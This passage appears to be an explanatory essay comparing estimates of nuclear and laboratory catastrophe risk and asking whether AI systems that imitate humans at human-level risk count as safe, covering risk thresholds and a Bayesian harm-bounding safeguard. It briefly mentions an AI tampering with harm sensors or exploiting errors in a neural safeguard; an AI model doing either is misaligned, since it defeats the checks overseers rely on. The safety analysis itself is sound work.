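Podvig still thinks that Petrov acted bravely and correctly, but accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm. The evidence about Soviet incidents consists mostly of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The autumn of 1983 was a bad time for a mistake. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union put aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert during a NATO exercise that November.

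Historians and analysts disagree about how dangerous such episodes have been. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful and none of the incidents had come very close to war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

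During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, questions whether the danger was that great. Even if Kennedy's estimate was too high, it matters for imitation because he believed it when he chose to confront the Soviet Union. A faithful copy of him would accept the same gamble, and a check for mistakes would not stop it.

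### Estimates of nuclear risk

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed that the other had attacked. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that have to combine to produce an accident. If false alarms of type i arrive xᵢ times a year, and each leads to war only if several further failures occur with probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on, the yearly rate of war is

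x = Σᵢ xᵢ · pᵢ₁ · pᵢ₂ · …

and the chance of at least one war in t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

American data for 1977 to 1983 show six alarms serious enough for a "threat assessment conference", or about 0.86 a year. If Russia has the same rate, 2% of these alarms reach the country's leaders, and the leaders launch in a third of those cases, the rate of war is 2 × 0.86 × 0.02 × 1/3, or about 1.1% a year.

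The 2% is only for illustration, and the one-third is based on a single case. Barrett and colleagues knew of one occasion when a leader explicitly considered launching in response to a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian scientific rocket, and President Yeltsin decided not to respond. The model starts by treating every probability as equally plausible. If an event has never happened in n opportunities, the average estimate is then 1/(n + 2), which is one in three when n = 1. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the weaknesses of their method may be most obvious at this step.

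They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. In their June 2013 preprint, the median estimate is 0.9% a year, the mean is 2%, and the 90% range is 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the bottom of the range to 0.001%. The model omits many ways things could go wrong, so the true risk could also be higher.

The model also assumes that Russian procedures work much like American ones, which Podvig disputes for the Soviet period. It finds that taking one country's forces off alert half of the time reduces the risk by about a quarter, so the risk should fall by about half if one of the two countries never launched on warning alone. Podvig's objection would therefore lower the estimated risk without making it negligible. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a launch based on reliable warning data.

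Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, instead surveyed people's judgements. In the survey, led by the Forecasting Research Institute, they asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Spread evenly over 20 years, these are about 0.26% and 0.05% a year. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%.

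Participants also estimated the chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation anywhere by 2030. The medians were 1.3% for experts and 0.1% for superforecasters, or roughly 0.24% and 0.02% a year. The fault tree's median for the United States and Russia alone is about four times the experts' median and 50 times the superforecasters'.

Skilled forecasters can disagree far more than this. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a March 2022 test in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest. In another project that year, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35% and judged an accident or false alarm the most likely route to escalation.

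### Infections and escapes from laboratories

Laboratories provide more data, because small accidents are common. Robert Pike counted 4,079 infections acquired in laboratories between 1930 and 1978, 168 of them fatal. In an earlier version of his count, fewer than a fifth of the infections followed a known accident, so workers often didn't know what they had done wrong. For 2000 to 2021, Blacksell and colleagues (2024) found published reports of 309 infected people, eight deaths and 16 escapes of microbes from laboratories. These reviews don't include the number of people at risk or the hours they worked, so they don't give a rate.

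Henkel and colleagues (2012) could estimate an infection rate because American laboratories must report any release of certain dangerous microbes and toxins, and about 10,000 people a year had permission to work with them. From 2004 to 2010 there were 11 reported infections, and none of them spread to anyone else. That is about one infection per 6,400 person-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) cite a much higher rate, about one infection per 100 full-time years of work, in one set of American government laboratories. Part of the difference may be that many people with permission to handle a microbe seldom do.

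An infection becomes a catastrophe only if the microbe spreads. In 1979 anthrax spores from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, but anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person. In 2004 two researchers in Beijing caught SARS at their institute, and the outbreak reached nine people and killed one before health workers stopped it.

The strongest candidate for a human-caused pandemic is the 1977 influenza, an H1N1 virus that appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Influenza normally changes every year, but this virus was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, and it mostly infected people too young to have been exposed to them. By a common estimate, it killed 700,000 people, just short of the millions that define a catastrophe here.

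The virus had most likely been in a freezer, but researchers disagree about how it got out. Rozo and Gronvall (2015) compared a laboratory accident, a deliberate release, and a vaccine trial or challenge experiment that went wrong, and thought the last most plausible. Peter Palese, an influenza researcher, reported that a Chinese virologist told him scientists had deliberately exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. Soviet and Chinese laboratories denied responsibility at the time, and no document has settled the matter. If the cause was a vaccine trial, the decision that led to the deaths would have been official policy rather than one person's mistake.

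If we count 1977 as the only such pandemic since scientists first isolated a human influenza virus in 1933, the rate is one in 93 years, or 1.1% a year, with a 95% range from 0.03% to 6%. The estimate doubles if Covid-19, which killed many millions, also came from a laboratory, but its origin is still in dispute. Neither estimate accounts for the increase in the number of laboratories since 1933.

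### From infections to a yearly pandemic risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk from experiments that make dangerous influenza strains more transmissible. They started with four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years at high-security American laboratories, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They multiplied this rate by published estimates, from 5% to 60%, of the chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. The result is a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of such an outbreak per laboratory-year, or between 1% and about 10% for ten laboratories working for ten years.

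Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did such experiments, objected that the infection rate was based on less careful work with different microbes. His staff used extra protective equipment and had vaccines and antiviral drugs available. He multiplied the risk by a reduction factor for each precaution and concluded that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

The two sides differ by a factor of at least three million, and Fouchier's figure is more than twice the age of the universe. Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed calculations applies to Fouchier's figure. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that his calculation is unsound, and in that case the lower figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby is right, the risk is about one in ten million per year. That would be reassuring for one laboratory, but it is over 3,000 times his estimate. His criticism of the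 infection rate still has force, because a few infections with other microbes are a poor guide to the risk at a specially equipped influenza laboratory.

The American government commissioned a full assessment of these experiments from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which reported in 2016 that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would cause infections. It mostly compared the risks of different experiments instead.

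### Histories with nobody left to record them

All these estimates rely on a past that somebody survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called the resulting bias an "anthropic shadow". Let P be the chance of a certain catastrophe in some period, and Q the chance that people survive it if it happens. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share that include the catastrophe is

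PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is one half and Q is one tenth, this share is 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from the frequency of such catastrophes in their past would get 9% on average, when the true risk was 50%. As Q approaches zero, survivors find almost no such catastrophes in their past, however likely they were.

Critics of the anthropic shadow accept the formula but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose one theory gives humanity an even chance of extinction between 1945 and today, another rules extinction out, and the two seemed equally plausible in 1945. By ordinary reasoning, our survival lowers the probability of the dangerous theory from one half to one third. If we treat our survival as uninformative because nobody could have observed anything else, the probability stays at one half. Toby Crisford (2022) and Jessica Taylor (2023) have argued against the anthropic shadow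 in online essays. Someone alive in 1945 could have predicted that she might well be dead by now, so her survival is evidence about the danger. Taylor argues that survival is evidence even for people who reason as if they were a random member of everyone who ever lives. A dangerous world contains fewer people born after the danger, so being one of them is still evidence of safety.

The dispute hardly affects most estimates of nuclear or pandemic risk. A war that killed ten million people would leave over eight billion to record it, so Q is close to one and the shadow has almost no effect. Even with P at one half and Q at 0.9, the observed share would be 47%. The shadow matters for extinction, where the dangerous theory has a one-in-three chance of being right even by the critics' reasoning.

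### Luck or working safeguards

Counting near misses can overstate the risk of catastrophe, because a near miss may only show that a safeguard worked. This is the opposite of the error caused by the anthropic shadow, which hides catastrophes that leave no survivors to record them. American warning centres held 999 conferences about possible missile launches between 1977 and 1983. Six of these alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the highest-level conference, which brings in the president.

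| What counts as a trial | Number | Reached the president | 95% upper limit on the share that would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm that led to a conference | 999 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Alarms that led to a threat assessment conference | 6 | 0 | 39% |

Routine checks dealt with nearly all of the 999 alarms, so counting them all as narrow escapes would greatly overstate the danger. But counting them all as successes would give too much confidence in the last safeguards, which only six alarms tested. None of those six occurred during a crisis like the one in 1962, when officers might have been more willing to believe them.

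The list of near misses is also incomplete. Bennett, a political scientist, points out that governments keep many records secret, so the known cases are a biased sample and the real number is presumably higher. He thinks a fuller list could still help set a lower bound on the risk. That would require judging how close each case came, which Chatham House and Tertrais disagree about.

### Whose probability it is

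The figures so far are for the whole world, two countries, or a laboratory. It isn't clear what a single demonstrator's share of such a risk would be.

Suppose a duty officer passes on a false alarm as genuine one time in ten. Each of three command centres above her also lets one in ten through, and the country's leaders then launch one time in 100. The chance that a false alarm leads to war is

0.1 × 0.1³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

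The officer's own error rate is 10%, and the chance of war with her at the desk is one in a million. That whole risk would disappear if she never erred, but it would also disappear if any one of the command centres never erred, or if the leaders never did. Attributing the full risk to each of the five would therefore give a total five times the actual risk.

The theorems use the chance of war with her at the desk, assuming everyone else carries on as before. Replacing only her with an exact copy would keep the risk at one in a million. Copies of her could also run the three command centres, each making mistakes exactly as often as the people it replaced. If whatever fooled one copy fooled them all, the risk would then rise to 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000.

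The probability of war when she decides also includes wars she has nothing to do with. Suppose the risk from all causes is 1%, and a decision of hers adds one in a million to it. A quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth of her actions could raise the whole risk at most tenfold, to 10%. Applying the factor of ten only to the risk above that of her safest option gives a tighter bound of 1% plus ten in a million. But no record of wars could reveal an increase of one in a million, so somebody would have to estimate it from a model of the whole system.

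Changes to that system can raise or lower the risk even if everyone in it behaves as before. Moving missile submarines far from the other country's coast would give leaders more time to discover that an alarm was false. Barrett and colleagues calculated that if both countries did this, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, even with officers no more careful and leaders no less willing to launch. Each government keeps its forces ready partly because the other does, so a dangerous arrangement can persist even if every official is cautious. Similarly, a laboratory technician's infection rate may depend on her own behavior, but the institute decides whether she handles a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

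Developers could try to avoid the problem by treating the whole institution as the demonstrator, as they could with the operator and checker at the plant. The probability would then be well defined as long as the institution's rivals behaved as they had before. But only a few nuclear command systems have existed, and the training data would contain very few real emergencies. If Chatham House is right that people sometimes prevented disaster by ignoring protocol, a program trained mainly on drills would have thousands of examples of officers following the rules and almost none of officers breaking them for a good reason.

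Each estimate below therefore applies to a system of people, rules and machines. The survey figures are the answers spread evenly over 20 years.

| Catastrophe | Source and method | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war | Barrett and colleagues, fault tree | 0.9% per year (mean 2%) | 0.02% to 7% (90% range) |
| The same, if possible only in a crisis | Barrett and colleagues, fault tree | 0.3% per year (mean 1%) | 0.001% to 5% (90% range) |
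| Nuclear weapons kill over ten million | Williams and colleagues, 110 experts | 0.26% per year | 0.05% to 1.0% (middle half) |
| The same | Williams and colleagues, 41 superforecasters | 0.05% per year | 0.008% to 0.12% (middle half) |
| Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters | 0.35% for the year | Only the combined figure |
| Influenza pandemic that people caused | Count of one disputed case since 1933 | 1.1% per year | 0.03% to 6% (95% range) |
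| Pandemic from enhanced influenza research | Lipsitch and Inglesby, infection records | None given | 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year |
| The same, for one laboratory | Fouchier, product of precautions | Below 1 in 33 billion per year | None given |

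## Whether matching human risk counts as safe

Suppose AI systems replaced the staff of these command posts and laboratories and copied them so faithfully that every risk in the table stayed the same. Whether those systems would be safe depends on the standard. A system meets the human parity standard if it is no more dangerous than a human doing the same task. It meets an absolute standard only if its risk is below a fixed limit, however dangerous humans are.

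### The case for parity

People who favour parity with human risk point out that society already lives with that risk. Governments license drivers, and passengers get into taxis, knowing that some drivers will kill somebody. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, proposed inferring which risks are acceptable from the risks people already run. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits him with the first formal frameworks for risk analysis. By Starr's reasoning, a public that accepts human drivers who cause one death per 100 million miles has no reason to reject a machine with the same death rate.

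Supporters also argue that replacing a human with an equally dangerous machine does not change the total risk. Banning the machine would save no lives, because a human would do the same work and cause just as many deaths.

They also argue that delay leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves, of the research organisation RAND, modelled what would happen if America allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all their scenarios the earlier start saved more lives, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades. At the 2025 rate of 36,640 road deaths a year, replacing all human driving with cars 10% safer would save about 3,700 lives a year, so a ten-year wait would mean about 37,000 more deaths. The result could change if early crashes turned the public against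 the cars.

### Parity in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two aims for the government's safety principles. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads should be safer with them than without. A car that drives like a careful person is safer than the average driver. But if cheap driverless travel led people to travel many more miles, cars could meet the first aim and still miss the second.

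In June 2026 the government published draft principles in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposed a safety standard equal to that of careful and competent drivers, and no higher, mainly because nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure. A higher standard would also go beyond a planned United Nations regulation and might delay cars that would save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought equivalence too low a standard for machines that never get tired. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was to close on 9 September, and the final principles were to go to Parliament in 2027.

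The draft principles describe how a car should behave, for example by anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, but don't set a crash rate. The government reasons that cars that behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. That seems plausible for ordinary crashes, but a test of behaviour can't reveal a fatal mistake that happens once in 100 million miles. RoSPA, an accident-prevention charity, has warned that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences, since people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

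In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set a standard slightly stricter than matching human risk. It said the state should license automated systems only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. If a system met that standard, the commission did not consider the remaining unavoidable risks a reason to keep it off the road.

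France requires a new railway or metro system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. A driverless metro can therefore have more accidents at the doors if a large enough drop in collisions makes up for them. The rule compares whole systems, including signals and staff, so it doesn't credit a train driver with safety that comes from the signals.

### How much safer people want machines to be

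Surveys suggest that many people want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from human drivers or driverless cars. Respondents found driverless cars as tolerable as human drivers only when the cars were four to five times as safe. Half wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than it is today. Waymo's own figures show that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them between five and six times as safe on that measure. That would meet the demand for cars four to five times as safe, but would fall well short of a hundredfold reduction.

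Part of the explanation may be that most people think they drive better than average. To someone who believes she is twice as safe as the average driver, a self-driving car that matches the average seems twice as dangerous as driving herself. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that this belief and a general distrust of algorithms both made people demand extremely high levels of safety before they would use self-driving cars.

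The British government also held six workshops, described in the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and liked it more once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. All this research concerns crashes that kill a few people at a time, so it doesn't show how much safer than humans the public would want an AI in charge of nuclear weapons to be.

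### Limits that don't depend on humans

Other industries set fixed numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several of them. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours.

Regulators based that limit roughly on the existing level of risk. According to their guidance on aircraft design, airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of on-board systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, giving each 10⁻⁹ per hour.

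A perfect copy of a human pilot would probably break this rule. Airlines have about 9 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight-hour. If pilots cause half of them, a copy would cause about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight-hour. That would be 45 times the limit if regulators counted the copy's errors as one kind of system failure.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator of a plant must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Human parity doesn't require this, so if a cheap relief valve would halve the risk at the imaginary plant, a faithful copy of the operator would meet parity without the valve, but the plant would fail the British test.

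Many regulators also require accidents that kill more people to be less likely. They plot the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people against N, and require a site's curve to stay below a set line. The Health and Safety Executive has proposed a limit of one in 5,000 per year for accidents that kill 50 people or more. If the limit is inversely proportional to N, the line is 10⁻²/N. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites is stricter, at 10⁻³/N².

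| Deaths, N | Yearly limit, 0.01/N | Yearly limit, 10⁻³/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 6 × 10²² |

Real limits differ just as much. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year. The bottom two rows of the table go far beyond what regulators designed the lines for. Still, a yearly risk of nuclear war between 0.05% and 1% is at least 50,000 times even the looser limit for a million deaths.

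### A century at the human rate

The formula behind the rule of three, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of getting through n years at a constant yearly risk p.

| Yearly risk | Chance of getting through 100 years | Chance of getting through 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

If the human rate of catastrophe is 1% a year, a world run by perfect imitators is more likely than not to have one within a century. Supporters of parity can reply that a world run by the original humans faces the same risk, so the imitators have done no harm.

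But human risk might not stay at 1% a year. If it started there and halved every decade, the chance of getting through the century without the catastrophe would be 82%, and the chance of never having it would be almost as high. Faithful copies of today's staff would stay at 1% unless somebody retrained them on safer people or added new safeguards. So an imitator that matches humans when it starts work could, 50 years later, be much more dangerous than the humans who would otherwise have the job.

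### A stricter limit for extinction

The dispute over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider produced an argument for much lower limits. The analysis in which Tegmark and Bostrom later found a flaw put the chance of disaster at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years of operation, a bound described there as "safe and stringent". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied this bound by the six billion people then alive, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill exactly 120 people.

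Kent argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives, because societies, like people who buy insurance, are averse to risk. He stresses that 2 × 10⁻⁸ was an upper limit and that the true risk was probably zero. But if a safety case relies on the limit alone, he thinks we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high.

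He then derives a limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which did not accept more than a one in a million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. Spreading the same expected loss over everyone alive gives

5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

If future people count equally, the limit falls further. The Earth may remain habitable for a billion years. If ten billion people are alive at any time during that period and each lives 100 years, there will be 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times as many as there are now. Counting them all lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year.

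One objection is that these limits ignore benefits. Kent replies that his point about 120 deaths already allows for them, because people would reject such a collider even knowing what physicists might learn from it. He concedes that a full comparison of harms and benefits might show 10⁻¹⁵ to be too strict. He also admits that it is hard to say who is harmed by the loss of future lives, since people who never exist can't miss anything.

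Another objection is that nobody could live by such a rule. Kent answers that we should wait for specific examples of worthwhile activities it would stop. But if Ord and colleagues are right about flawed calculations, the rule might forbid any project whose risk somebody has to calculate.

Some physicists instead proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent objects that one risk doesn't justify another, just as the fact that everybody eventually dies would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent.

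*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that the lawyer and judge Richard Posner proposed a federal board to review research in certain fields and forbid any project that created an "undue risk to human survival". The board would still have had to decide how much risk was undue.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, reasons in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) that if a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction from AI must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he puts the factor at 10 million to 50 million.

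The two factors differ partly because of units. A 10% chance of extinction spread over a century is about 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times a yearly limit of one in 100 million and a million times a limit of one in a billion. Comparing a total risk of 10% to 50% with a yearly limit of one in 100 million gives a factor of 10 million to 50 million. The first comparison is fairer, though both factors are enormous if the estimates of extinction risk are roughly right.

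Russell's nuclear figure is also only one of several. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an American requirement that large core meltdowns be expected less than once in 10,000 years. With that figure, Russell's reasoning would give a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. His step from meltdown to extinction is also lenient. If the allowed risk fell in proportion to the number of deaths, making the limit 100 times stricter would be enough only if a meltdown killed 80 million people.

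*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a far looser limit by weighing the risk against the wealth that advanced AI might create. In its model, a single, immediate risk of extinction is worth taking only if it is below 0.28%, but a continuing risk from AI that grows with people's consumption is never worth taking.

| Proposed limit on extinction | Probability | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
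|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | 0.28%, once | 22 million |
| Russell | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year | 80 to 8 a year |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ per year | 8 a year |
| Kent, present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | 1 in 125,000 years |
| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² per year | 1 in about a trillion years |

These proposed limits differ by many orders of magnitude, but a human risk of extinction of 0.1% a year would exceed nearly all of them, and within three years the cumulative risk would exceed even the loosest.

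### Replacing a person and adding one

Parity with humans on each task leaves total risk unchanged only if the amount of dangerous work stays the same. If an imitator is k times as dangerous as a human at each task, and the number of tasks grows by a factor of m, total risk is roughly km times what it was. At parity, k is 1, so ten times as many tasks means roughly ten times the risk. To keep total risk unchanged, the imitator would have to be about a tenth as dangerous as a human at each task.

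Suppose ten laboratories each have a 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic, the upper figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby. Their combined risk is about 1% a year, and replacing all their staff with perfect imitators would not change it. But skilled virologists are scarce and copies of software are cheap, so there might soon be 100 such laboratories. The combined risk would then be about 9.5% a year, even though each laboratory would be no riskier than one staffed by humans.

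Even a one-for-one replacement may add to the risk. A virologist who loses her job to an imitator may set up a laboratory elsewhere, and then both are doing dangerous work. Developers would need to know what the displaced person will do next before calling the imitator a replacement.

Some imitators would do jobs that no human has ever done. One example is the "singleton" in Cohen's 2019 proposal, a household of imitators powerful enough to police the world. There is no human level of risk for it to match, so any risk it brings is new.

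Koessler and colleagues make a similar distinction. When AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, they think a limit should usually apply to the increase in risk. When AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, they think the limit should apply to the whole risk. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

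The baseline for measuring the increase is often unclear. If ten developers release systems one after another, and each raises the risk of a cyberattack by 5% over the level it found, the risk ends up 63% higher. Koessler and colleagues also worry about developers who count the systems they expect from competitors as part of the existing risk. Each could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

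### Risk thresholds for advanced AI

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that raises the chance of terrorists getting a biological weapon by more than 0.01%. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that leading AI companies did not appear to have such limits. Instead, the companies used capability thresholds, which require extra safety measures once a model can do certain things, such as give useful instructions for making a weapon.

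Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are better in principle, because society cares about harm and not about capabilities as such. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. The paper therefore recommends that companies choose risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. It considers regulators the most legitimate choice for setting the limits.

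Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define those thresholds by capability. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it doesn't set the maximum probability that a risk threshold would also need. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards, but only after checking that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

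Governments have not settled how much AI risk is acceptable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, sets no specific tolerances. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to decide what risk they will accept, but does not require them to express it as a probability.

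The idea of a fixed barrier has gained support in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell reads Amodei's essay as also asking that systems meet certain conditions before release, as aeroplanes and medicines must. He says Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agree with Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg and President Trump do not. NDTV reports that Russell has separately urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

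Any such limit must also specify how many systems it covers. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, then later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Similarly, if each of 1,000 AI systems is allowed a one in 100 million chance per year of causing extinction, the total could reach one in 100,000 per year.

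### Bounding harm without a human standard

An absolute limit is useful only if a program can stay below it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action against a fixed limit, C, that doesn't depend on what a human would do. The method resembles the cautious imitator's, but the program's list contains theories of how the world works instead of models of a person. Each theory predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. The program keeps the theories that are plausible enough given its data, and rejects the action if any of them predicts a chance of harm above C.

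Suppose the managers of the imaginary plant set C at 10⁻⁹ per decision, and the program has three theories about the bypass valve.

| | Weight | Predicted chance of a release if the valve opens |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.90 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Theory 2 | 0.09 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Theory 3 | 0.01 | 1 |

With α at 0.05, the program ignores theory 3 under the same rule as the cautious imitator. Theory 2 remains, and its prediction is far above the limit, so the program leaves the valve shut. If theory 2 later loses enough weight because its predictions fail, the program may open the valve, which would be a disaster if theory 3 were true. As with the cautious imitator, the chance that the program ever drops the true theory is at most α/w, so the designers have to choose a small α.

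Over t decisions, the total chance of harm is then at most Ct + α/w. The cautious imitator's bound has 2Pt in place of Ct. The designers choose C, but P depends on the operator, and they can at best estimate it. If C is 10⁻⁹ per decision, the bound for ten years at the plant is about 0.09% plus α/w.

However, the method makes assumptions that imitation avoids. Its list of theories must include the true theory of the world, including whatever determines whether an action is harmful. Somebody also has to specify harm, at least in words, and arrange for data about it. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related problem, which is that "harm has occurred" and "the sensors have recorded harm" make identical predictions while the sensors work. If the program keeps both theories, and the first counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the program can still avoid tampering.

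The program must also have something safe to do when it rejects every action. In the experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the episode ended when this happened, but a program controlling a reactor can't safely stop while pressure is rising.

That experiment was a game with ten possible actions, in which too large a reward caused an explosion. When α was very small, the program rejected almost every action, so it seldom caused an explosion but earned little. Even a version given the true theory often caused an explosion when the limit was 10% per action, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

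Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have a working safeguard. Computing the weights of realistic theories is very hard, and a neural network that approximated them might make errors that an agent could learn to exploit. They suggest that a human mentor could keep the program from being too cautious by demonstrating harmless behaviour, but this part of the method would then also depend on a safe demonstrator.

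### Accepted or merely endured

Supporters and opponents of parity disagree about whether people have accepted the present human risk or just can't escape it. Drivers have some choice about the risk they take and get something in return, but nobody alive chose the risk of nuclear war in the same way. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it, so people in those countries still bear the risk.

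Starr's own work gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. He estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) also questioned whether existing risks show what people find acceptable. They asked 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, and the participants thought many of the current risks were too high. If that view is common, an AI that copies the present level of risk would reproduce risks that people already want to reduce.

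A defender of parity can grant all this and still allow an AI to replace a human one-for-one, because refusing would not lower the risk. Opponents can accept that reasoning for a taxi driver, or even for a duty officer at a warning centre, without calling the result safe. They think parity justifies a replacement only while nothing safer is available.

They also disagree about whether imitators would replace people or add to the number of people and systems doing the same work. This is easier to settle, because governments can count the laboratories, the miles driven or the copies in use before and after a system arrives. The second aim of the British Act requires a similar comparison for roads, between safety with automated vehicles and what it would have been without them, but no comparable rule covers an imitator in a virus laboratory.
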